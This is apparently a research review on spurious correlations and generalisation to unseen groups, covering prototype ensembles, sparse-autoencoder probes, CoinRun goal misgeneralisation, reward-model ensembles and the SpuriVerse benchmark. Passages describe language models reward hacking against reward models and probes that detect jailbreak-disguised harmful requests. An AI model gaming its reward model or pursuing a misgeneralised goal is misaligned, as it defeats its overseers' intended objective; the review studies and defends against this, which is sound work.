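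The three datasets for attribute generalisation also differ widely. ImageNetBG shows nine kinds of object against new backgrounds, so a network can succeed by ignoring the background, as in the green square example. For NICO++, Yang and colleagues removed pairs of object and setting with fewer than 75 images from the training set, but all six settings still occur in training, so the dataset actually tests missing combinations. Living17 has 17 categories of living things and tests new subtypes of each, as in the kite example.

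The next table gives their worst-group scores when the methods had no attribute labels. ImageNetBG and Living17 have no attribute labels at all, so "group" means class for those two datasets.

| Method | ImageNetBG | NICO++ | Living17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.8% | 35.0% | 27.7% |
| Group DRO | 76.4% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 77.0% | 30.6% | 28.3% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 74.4% | 38.0% | 26.3% |
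| Highest score of any method | 78.2% | 38.0% | 33.1% |

The Living17 figures are probably averages over all classes. Yang and colleagues give a full breakdown for another setting, in which ordinary training averaged 28.2% on Living17 and got 8.7% on the worst class. Their summary lists the 28.2% average.

No method improved much on ordinary training. The best gain on ImageNetBG was 1.4 points. Choosing the model differently had a larger effect, since ordinary networks scored 81.0% instead of 76.8% when Yang and colleagues selected them by their test scores, which nobody could do in practice. On NICO++ the best gain was 3.0 points, within the variation between runs. The gain of 5.4 points on Living17 looks more solid, but the baseline was weak. Su and colleagues trained the same kind of network from scratch on the same number of Living17 images and got 56.8% accuracy on new subtypes, about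 twice the baseline's.

Several of the methods could not have helped on ImageNetBG and Living17. They give more weight to rare classes, but the classes in these datasets are equally common, so the methods become ordinary training. Three of them have exactly the same scores as ordinary training on both datasets.

Raising worst-group accuracy can also lower precision, the share of a classifier's predictions of a given label that are right. On CelebA, group DRO with attribute labels raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but precision fell from 76.4% to 61.5% for the label where it was lowest. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off in several datasets and warn against judging methods by worst-group accuracy alone.

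None of the 20 methods trains classifiers to disagree. *Just Train Twice* and Learning from Failure each train two models, but use one only to find examples that the other should weight more heavily. The comparison therefore shows that reweighting and similar methods do little for groups with new attributes, but it doesn't test diversification.

### An ensemble of prototypes

To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, supply a test of diversity on nine of the same datasets, including these three. Their method, the diversified prototypical ensemble (DPE), works as follows:

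1. Train a network in the ordinary way, then freeze it and discard its head.
2. Place one prototype for each class in the network's representation. A prototype is a point that training can move, and an image is most likely to belong to the class whose prototype is nearest.
3. Train these prototypes on a random sample of held-out images with equal numbers from each class.
4. Freeze them and train another set on a new random sample, with a penalty for resembling the earlier sets. Repeat until every class has 15 prototypes.
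5. To classify an image, average the probabilities from the 15 sets.

For an image with representation f(x), each set gives class y a probability proportional to

exp(−D(f(x), p_y)),

where p_y is the prototype for that class. The distance D is measured after rescaling both points to length 1, and then multiplied by a learned constant. For example, suppose the prototypes for squares and circles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an image lies at (0.8, 0.6). Its distances from them are 0.63 and 0.89. If the constant is 5, the probability of "square" is about 79%.

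The penalty for a new set is proportional to

Σ_k Σ_{i≠j} |p_i^(k) · p_j^(k)|,

where p_i^(k) is the prototype for class k in set i. The dot product is large when two prototypes of a class point in the same direction and zero when they are perpendicular. One prototype for "waterbird" might therefore end up near birds floating on water and another near birds in flight. The random samples in steps 3 and 4 are another source of variety.

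Unlike DivDis and D-BAT, DPE does not need unlabelled images of the new groups, because its penalty compares the positions of prototypes instead of predictions. This also makes the penalty easier to satisfy without learning anything new. If a representation contains two copies of the same information, two sets of prototypes can use one copy each, and they will be perpendicular but still give the same answer for every image.

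To and colleagues used two versions of the frozen network. One is the ordinary network from the comparison by Yang and colleagues. The other, stronger one was trained for longer and, for images, with stronger augmentation using random crops and flips. The table gives worst-group accuracy with the stronger network on datasets where every group occurs in training. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays. For the last column, To and colleagues used group labels for the held-out examples to balance the samples by group instead of by class.

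| Dataset | Stronger network alone | DPE, no group labels | DPE, group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.9% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | 66.5% | 84.6% | 90.3% |
| MetaShift | 80.0% | 83.6% | 91.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.5% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| CivilComments | 69.4% | 68.9% | 70.8% |
| CheXpert | 75.6% | 76.8% | 76.0% |

Without group labels, DPE outperformed the network's own head on five of the six datasets. With group labels, it did slightly better on Waterbirds and CelebA than the DFR results reported by Kirichenko and colleagues. Average accuracy rose from 92.1% to 96.0% on Waterbirds but fell from 94.0% to 91.9% on CelebA.

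For the three datasets with new groups, To and colleagues report results only without group labels:

| Dataset | Original network → with DPE | Stronger network → with DPE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | 76.8% → 87.9% | 86.4% → 88.1% |
| NICO++ | 35.0% → 50.0% | 33.3% → 50.0% |
| Living17 | 48.0% → 54.0% | 53.3% → 63.0% |

These gains are much larger than those of any method in the earlier comparison, and To and colleagues present them as progress on one of the hardest kinds of shift. But DPE makes several changes at once: it trains on held-out images, replaces a linear head with prototypes, and makes the prototypes differ.

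### Where DPE's gains come from

A better network accounts for most of the improvement on ImageNetBG. Longer training and stronger augmentation raised worst-group accuracy by 9.6 points without an ensemble, and DPE then added only 1.7. With the original network, DPE added 11.1 points, reaching almost the same accuracy as the better network with DPE. Either change alone gives most of the gain, so diversity is not necessary for handling these new backgrounds.

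Held-out data alone cannot explain the result with the original network. DFR also fits a new head to held-out images, but it reached only 74.4% on ImageNetBG, compared with 87.9% for DPE. The original features must therefore have contained enough information to handle the new backgrounds, and the prototypes somehow made that information easier to use. To and colleagues also found that their ensemble outperformed an equally large ensemble of linear heads on ImageNetBG and Living17. This favours prototypes over linear heads, but it does not show that the prototypes had to be diverse.

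Validation images matter more on NICO++, where Yang and colleagues removed the rare pairs from the training set but kept up to 25 images of each for validation. DPE trains its prototypes on these validation images, so the prototypes had examples of the rare pairs even though the frozen network did not. This is closer to retraining a head with a few examples of each rare group than to handling an unseen group. DFR had the same advantage and reached 38.0% on the worst group, while the ensemble of linear heads got 0%.

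The NICO++ scores are also very coarse. The plan was to test each pair on 50 images, but a score of 33.3% is impossible with 50 images, so at least one group must be smaller. DPE scored 50.0% in every run with both networks, possibly because the score depends on only a handful of images. Yang and colleagues also got 50.0% without an ensemble, using ordinary training and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images. They got 33.3% when the pretraining used the standard ImageNet.

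The Living17 test subtypes were probably not new to the stronger network, which weakens what seems to be the best evidence for DPE, its 9.7-point gain with that network. Living17 takes its images from the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, including the subtypes it reserves for testing. Yang and colleagues trained from scratch on this dataset, but To and colleagues started with a pretrained ResNet-50. If that network was pretrained on ImageNet in the usual way, it had already learned to classify the test subtypes as separate classes.

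Their average accuracy of about 87% on Living17 supports this suspicion. It is far above what Su and colleagues got when training from scratch, and pretraining does not normally help so much when the subtypes are really new. Su and colleagues tested networks on 25 broad categories, using test subtypes from outside the 1,000 standard classes. Accuracy fell by 30.3 points from familiar to new subtypes without pretraining and by 28.0 points with it. DPE's gain on Living17 may therefore show that prototypes make good use of features the network already has, as they did on ImageNetBG.

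The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, suggest that diversity has a modest effect. When every set of prototypes trained on the same sample of images, adding more sets soon stopped helping. Using random samples improved the results, and adding the similarity penalty improved them further. But To and colleagues tested ensemble size on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and CheXpert, none of which has unseen groups. Compared with one prototype per class, worst-group accuracy was 2.4% higher with five and 3.7% higher with fifteen, and forty gave no further gain.

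These are relative increases. If Waterbirds followed the average, a single prototype per class would have reached about 90.7%, compared with 77.9% for the network's own head and 94.1% for the full ensemble. About four fifths of the gain would then come from retraining on balanced held-out data with one prototype per class, and the remaining fifth from using many different prototypes.

On Living17, the similarity penalty hardly seems to matter. Making it 50 times stronger changed worst-group accuracy from 63.0% to 62.0%, and none of the four strengths did better than the weakest. To and colleagues do not report a version with no penalty on this dataset, so its full contribution is unknown. The temperature, which controls how sharply probabilities fall with distance, had a much larger effect. Changing it lowered worst-group accuracy from 63.0% to 55.3%, which would leave DPE only 2 points above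 the stronger network's own head.

Other ways of making the classifiers diverse did not help with Living17's subtypes. To and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a decision tree and a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes) to the same held-out features. Combining these by vote gave 47.0% on the worst class, and training a fourth classifier to combine them gave 36.0%. The network's own head did better, at 53.3%. Decision trees may suit these features badly, but classifiers can also differ without any of them being good.

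To and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal explanation for why diverse prototypes help. They gave ChatGPT the images closest to some of the Waterbirds prototypes, and it described coherent themes, such as small yellow songbirds or forest birds in coastal scenes. This suggests that prototypes can pick out unlabelled subgroups, but it does not show that they can pick out subgroups missing from the data.

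### When the network never learned the core feature

Su and colleagues show more clearly what happens with new subtypes, because they trained their main networks from scratch. Each network learned broad categories from some of their subtypes and was tested on others. For example, 25 ImageNet categories had 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 new ones in testing. For iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, the categories were 25 biological orders, with 3,427 species in training and as many new ones in testing. The table gives results for a ResNet-50, except on CIFAR-100, a set of very small photographs, for which they used a ResNet-18. Nonliving26 is a companion dataset to Living17 that contains man-made objects.

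| Dataset | Accuracy, familiar → new subtypes | Average confidence, familiar → new subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7% → 44.8% | 90.9% → 78.5% |
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% |
| Nonliving26 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% |
| iNaturalist | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% |

Across five network designs, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on CIFAR-100, the ImageNet categories and the two BREEDS tasks (Living17 and Nonliving26), and by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points on these datasets.

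Accuracy on new kinds varied widely between categories, which the averages don't show. The ImageNet training data contained 117 kinds of dog, and accuracy was 98.7% on familiar kinds and 96.0% on new ones. It contained only three kinds of big cat, and accuracy fell from 96.0% on familiar kinds to 5.3% on new ones, about the same as random guessing among 25 categories. The network's average confidence on the new big cats was still about 86%.

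A network trained on 117 kinds of dog needs some feature that most dogs share, because learning each breed separately is hard. If there are only three kinds of big cat, it can learn the particular markings of each. These markings belong to the animal and identify it correctly, so they are not spurious in the way a background is, but they don't identify other kinds of big cat.

The number of subtypes is not the only difference between dogs and big cats, so Su and colleagues also varied it directly. They kept the number of training images per category fixed and changed only how many subtypes those images came from:

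| Subtypes per category in training | Accuracy, familiar subtypes | Accuracy, new subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 35.9% |
| 3 | 85.6% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 45.8% |

Training on four subtypes instead of one raised accuracy on new subtypes by almost 20 points, without extra images or a change in the training method. More varied training data therefore did far more here than the 20 methods did for Living17 in Yang and colleagues' comparison, though the datasets differ. The improvement from three subtypes to four was small, and the experiment did not test more than four.

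### Confidence as a warning sign

If a network cannot recognise a new subtype, low confidence could at least prompt a person to check its answer. Su and colleagues tested whether confidence falls on new subtypes by comparing them with corrupted images of familiar ones. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, and adjusted the severity until accuracy fell by as much as it did on new subtypes. Confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the corrupted images but only 9.9 points on the new subtypes.

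Standard corrections helped only partly. One, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's scores by a constant so that its confidence matches its accuracy on held-out data. Su and colleagues fitted the constant on familiar subtypes, as a practitioner would have to. On the ImageNet categories, this reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.5 to 1.4 points for familiar subtypes, but only from 21.7 to 17.8 points for new ones. Fitting the constant on the new subtypes instead closed most of their gap but made the network underconfident on familiar ones.

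Rescaling also cannot change which answers a network is most confident about. On the ImageNet categories, the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence fell from 0.93 on familiar subtypes to 0.78 on new ones. A system that answered only when it was confident would therefore make more mistakes on new subtypes, whatever constant it used for rescaling.

Su and colleagues also could not reliably detect the new subtypes. A confidence threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of images of familiar subtypes caught only 12% to 16% of images of new ones on the ImageNet categories and the BREEDS tasks, and 6% on iNaturalist. Measuring how far an image's representation lay from the nearest class average worked no better than chance. They attribute this to training only on broad labels, which makes the network pack all the subtypes of a category together, so a new subtype looks like the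 familiar ones.

This is a problem for methods that keep several heads and have a person settle their disagreements. If all the heads share a representation in which a new subtype looks familiar, they may all give the same wrong answer, and nobody will know that the image needed a label. Su and colleagues studied single networks, so they did not test this. D-BAT did make ensembles less confident on photographs from a different collection, but those ensembles had been trained to disagree on unlabelled images.

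## Tests on language models, reward models and game-playing agents

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers and datasets in which researchers knew the core and spurious features. Nobody has a list of these features for a language model. Researchers try to produce one with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a text) using a few active units called latents. Ideally, each latent represents one concept.

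For a list of activations y, one common design computes

z = TopK(W₁(y − b) + c) and ŷ = W₂z + b,

where TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b and c to bring the reconstruction ŷ close to y. It uses no labels.

A language model can represent more concepts than it has activations if the concepts overlap, but the overlap makes them hard to read out. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a method that exploits sparsity needs about 920 activations to recover the concepts, while a purely linear method needs about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096 activations, so there is good reason to hope that sparse methods can find features that linear ones miss.

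### Classifiers that use a few latents

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a text from a language model's activations. A dense probe uses all the activations, while a sparse probe uses only a few latents. If the latents are the right features, a sparse probe is the kind of rule favoured by Aaronson and colleagues' theorem.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents with standard probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly using the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two labels and fitted a logistic regression to them with an L1 penalty. They then tested whether adding this probe to a set of five standard kinds improved performance when they used validation data to choose one probe for each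 task. Adding it slightly lowered average performance when data were plentiful and balanced, and gave no meaningful gain when examples were few or labels were unbalanced. It also showed no advantage in a direct comparison on data with many wrong labels.

For eight tasks, the kind of text also changed between training and testing. Some test texts were in another language, and others had cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression on the raw activations generalised better than the sparse probe.

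The sparse probes might have failed because they used spurious latents. To check this, Kantamneni and colleagues had another AI model read descriptions of the top eight latents for three of the tasks and rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on new data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, much less than it had fallen when the data shifted.

The relevant latents themselves often failed to generalise. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", one latent was almost perfect in English, with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A probe that uses only this latent is as sparse as possible and depends on nothing irrelevant, but it still fails on French, much as the markings of three kinds of big cat did not help a network recognise a fourth.

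### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had expected sparse probes to generalise better than dense ones because sparse probes have less room to pick up minor spurious correlations. They tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), using harmful requests to a chat model. Some of the requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are pieces of text designed to get around a model's safeguards. The test set drew on datasets and jailbreaks that were absent from training.

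A dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar requests and about 0.999 on new ones. Sparse probes with at least five latents were nearly perfect on familiar requests but did worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data helped, but did not close the gap.

Part of the loss came from information the autoencoder discarded. When Smith and colleagues fitted a dense probe to the reconstruction ŷ instead of the original activations y, its score fell by 0.0018 on familiar test requests but by 0.048 on new ones. A reconstruction that seems adequate on familiar data can therefore lack information that matters when the data shifts.

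The latents did help the team clean its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison, which may have helped the dense probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. But they could also find this cue without an autoencoder, by checking which words in a large collection of text most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

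Sometimes a sparse autoencoder contains good latents that cannot be identified from the training data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that indicate whether a model can answer a question. On the dataset they used for the search, the best latent was about 80% accurate and a dense probe about 90%. On other datasets, the accuracy of both varied widely. A few of the latents matched the dense probe on one set of questions about short passages but did poorly on a set of yes-or-no questions. The autoencoder contained good latents for several of the new datasets, but the search had not picked them out. Combining several latents raised accuracy on familiar data but did not improve on the best single latent on new data. Choosing latents that generalise poses the same difficulty as choosing between a shape head and a colour head without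 labelled examples on which they differ.

### Reported gains

Other studies have found that sparse features make classifiers more robust. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compared ordinary features with "monosemantic" ones, which each respond to a single meaning. They trained a network on images from 100 ImageNet classes without labels, then fitted a linear head using labels of which some were random errors. They obtained monosemantic features either from a sparse autoencoder or by preventing the network's outputs from going below zero during training. The table gives test accuracy:

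| Features | No wrong labels | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 56.4% | 34.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 59.7% | 45.9% |
| Non-negative outputs | 66.7% | 62.3% | 48.1% |

The gains are large when most labels are wrong, but random label errors are a different problem from spurious features. A head can fit random errors only by memorising individual examples, because the errors follow no pattern, and monosemantic features seem to make that harder. If a background always matches the label, however, a monosemantic "water" feature would make that pattern easier to use. Zhang and colleagues also report higher accuracy on noisy images and some real distribution shifts, but they did not test groups of examples where a spurious correlation fails.

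They also fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a method that encourages sparse updates. Ordinary fine-tuning on a sentiment task raised an automatic score for harmful responses from 4.83 to 7.90, while the sparse version lowered it to 3.53. But the benefit depended heavily on the data. When they fine-tuned on general instructions instead, the scores were almost the same, at 6.12 and 6.04.

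For language models, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that probes on autoencoder latents outperformed ordinary probes on most tasks and transferred between languages. The method adds up each latent's activity over the text, then records only whether the latent was active. Kantamneni and colleagues object that the paper compared these probes only with ones that see a single position in the text. In their own tests, sparse probes that pooled activity over the whole text beat a dense single-position probe on 19.6% of datasets. This fell to 8.7% when the dense probes could also pool information.

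The best counterexample comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which describes a commercial filter for names, addresses and other personal information in messages to an AI agent, many of them in Japanese. For privacy reasons, the developers could train only on synthetic messages, but the filter had to work on real ones. Between synthetic and real messages, probes on latents lost less accuracy than probes on raw activations, including those that pooled information across the text.

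Goodfire is reporting on its own product, but it also reports results that favour other methods. A smaller language model that it fine-tuned for the task found as many exact matches as the sparse probe, and did better when partial matches counted. On English messages alone, the sparse probe had no advantage even on familiar data. Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones, such as a larger shift, an autoencoder with fewer latents, and a task that requires a decision about each word instead of the whole text. Its autoencoder had 8 times as many latents as the model had activations, compared with 32 times in most earlier work. Fewer latents may make a concept less likely to split into narrow variants, such as a "living room" latent that works only in English.

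### Wrong features or a wrong idea?

These failures could mean that sparse classifiers do not generalise better, or that the autoencoders found the wrong features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second explanation in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data.

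Simulations with withheld combinations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues also pointed to badly learned features, and they show that more data does not solve this problem. With 100 concepts, classical sparse coding recovered them almost perfectly after about 1,000 training examples, while sparse autoencoders did not catch up however many examples they had. On eight text tasks with Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for a dense probe and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. Better methods of finding features can therefore remove the sparse autoencoder's disadvantage against a dense probe, but sparse coding beat the probe by only 0.2 percentage points, and the test texts were of a familiar kind.

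Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argues that even a perfect autoencoder might not make sparse probes generalise much better than dense ones. He thinks the DeepMind experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and he finds the arguments for that idea fairly weak. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a clear gap between sparse and dense probes still suggests the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

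Marks sees more promise in having a person decide which latents a classifier may use. He and his colleagues tried this on biographies in which a person's occupation was correlated with gender. Once they knew about the correlation, they could remove the latents related to gender without any labelled examples that separated gender from occupation. In the squares and circles example, a person would delete the colour latents so that the classifier had to use shape, whereas a sparsity penalty would not favour either. The method requires latents that represent colour separately from shape and a person who knows that colour is irrelevant. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

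### Two goals that coincide in training

Researchers have run a small but direct test of diversification on a game-playing agent. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, the agent earns the same reward whether it learns to get the coin or to go right. An agent that learns to go right will still play skilfully when the coin is elsewhere, but may run past it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

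Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent on 100,000 such levels, then put the coin in random places. It often ended up jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Their own agent used a method called ACE, for "algorithm for concept extrapolation", which means extending a concept learned in training to situations where its old definition no longer settles what to do. (The later method by Daniels and colleagues has the same name.) It worked as follows:

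1. The agent trained on the original levels and recorded which situations brought a reward. Each record consisted of the last two images and the agent's action.
2. It explored 50 new levels, moving mostly to the right, and saved what it saw in the first 50 time steps of each. It received no rewards there.
3. ACE compared the old and new records and produced two hypotheses about the reward, which turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.
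4. A person looked at one image that scored highly under each hypothesis and chose the one that showed the intended goal.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two hypotheses. The table gives results on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
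|---|---|
| Random mix of moving and jumping right | 55.5% |
| Standard | 59.1% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.4% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.7% |

The random agent shows how often the coin happens to lie in the way. The standard agent beat it by only 3.6 points, which may just reflect skill at avoiding monsters, while ACE beat it by 16.2 points with a single human choice.

Averaging also worked better here than it does for a shape head and a colour head, which tie on a blue square. A classifier has to give the blue square one label, but an agent can often get the coin and then go to the right.

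The experiment has the same main requirement as DivDis and D-BAT, since the unlabelled levels must include coins away from the right-hand end. The ACE agent also had extra practice on the new levels, but the standard agent did not. Some of the ACE agent's lead could come from that practice, although it turned back for a coin it had jumped over, which suggests that its goal had changed. A fairer control would have given the standard agent the same practice with a reward for going right. Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE as proprietary and do not explain how it forms the hypotheses. They present the result as a step towards AI systems that people can trust in new situations, but they tested ACE on only one game.

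The goal an agent learns can also depend on what it learned earlier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. In tests, each agent had a choice of two objects, often ones that had never been its goal.

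The agents tended to rely on shape more than colour, whereas the image classifiers of Scimeca and colleagues relied mainly on colour. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned less about the second object's other feature. Someone who looked only at the last stage of training could therefore misjudge which goal the agent had learned.

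### Ensembles of reward models

In CoinRun, the game determines the reward. Developers of language models often instead use a reward model, a network that learns from people's preferences to score answers. As the language model learns to get higher scores, its answers can become unlike those in the reward model's training data. It may then learn to give answers that the reward model scores too highly, which is known as reward hacking or overoptimisation.

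Training several reward models can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each give a good answer a score of 6. One of them overrates length and gives a padded answer 9, while the other two give it 5. The padded answer wins on average, with 6.3, but loses if only the lowest score counts. If all three models overrate length and give it 9, it wins either way, and comparing their scores doesn't reveal the mistake.

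Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested cautious rules for combining the scores of several reward models. One rule used the lowest score, and another subtracted a penalty from the average when the models disagreed. Both reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also found that ensembles helped, especially when their members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. But some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors.

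These ensembles relied on random differences between their members rather than on a disagreement loss. The independently trained image networks did too, and they all learned to use the digit.

### Training on many spurious correlations

Another approach is to show a model many different spurious correlations that fail, in the hope that it relies less on such cues in general. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A typical error is to infer from a person's ski poles that they are skiing, when they are only walking.

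The SpuriVerse benchmark draws on 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human annotators narrowed these down to 194 errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature. An image generator then produced versions of each scene with and without the feature. The benchmark includes the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

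On the original 124 images, all 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing, though they scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions. GPT-4o's low score is unsurprising because the questions were selected from ones it had already failed. But the other models failed many of them too, so the models seem to share the same misleading associations.

They then fine-tuned two models on some of the correlations and tested them on others. In the table, "unseen" means original images whose spurious correlation did not occur in fine-tuning:

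| Fine-tuning data | Llama: unseen | Llama: ordinary | Qwen: unseen | Qwen: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original misleading images | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated misleading images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

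Fine-tuning on generated images roughly doubled accuracy on the unseen correlations, although each test set had only about 25 original images. There were ten generated images for every original one, so the amount of data may explain much of their advantage. No fine-tuning examples broke the particular correlations in the test, so the result is some evidence of generalisation to unseen groups. However, such examples may have appeared in the pretraining data.

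The same training lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 16.6 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Adding ordinary questions to the fine-tuning data recovered about half of this loss but reduced the gain. A warning in the prompt was less effective than fine-tuning, but it changed accuracy on ordinary questions by no more than about 2 points. Yang, Lee and colleagues told three models to describe possible spurious features first and then answer without relying on them, which raised accuracy on the original images by 14 to 26 points.

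They suggest that the models depend on shortcuts for some of their accuracy on ordinary questions, where cues such as ski poles usually point to the right answer. Fine-tuning may also have taught the models a new shortcut, which is to avoid the most obvious answer. That answer was wrong in nearly every misleading image, so avoiding it would work on those images but fail on ordinary questions.
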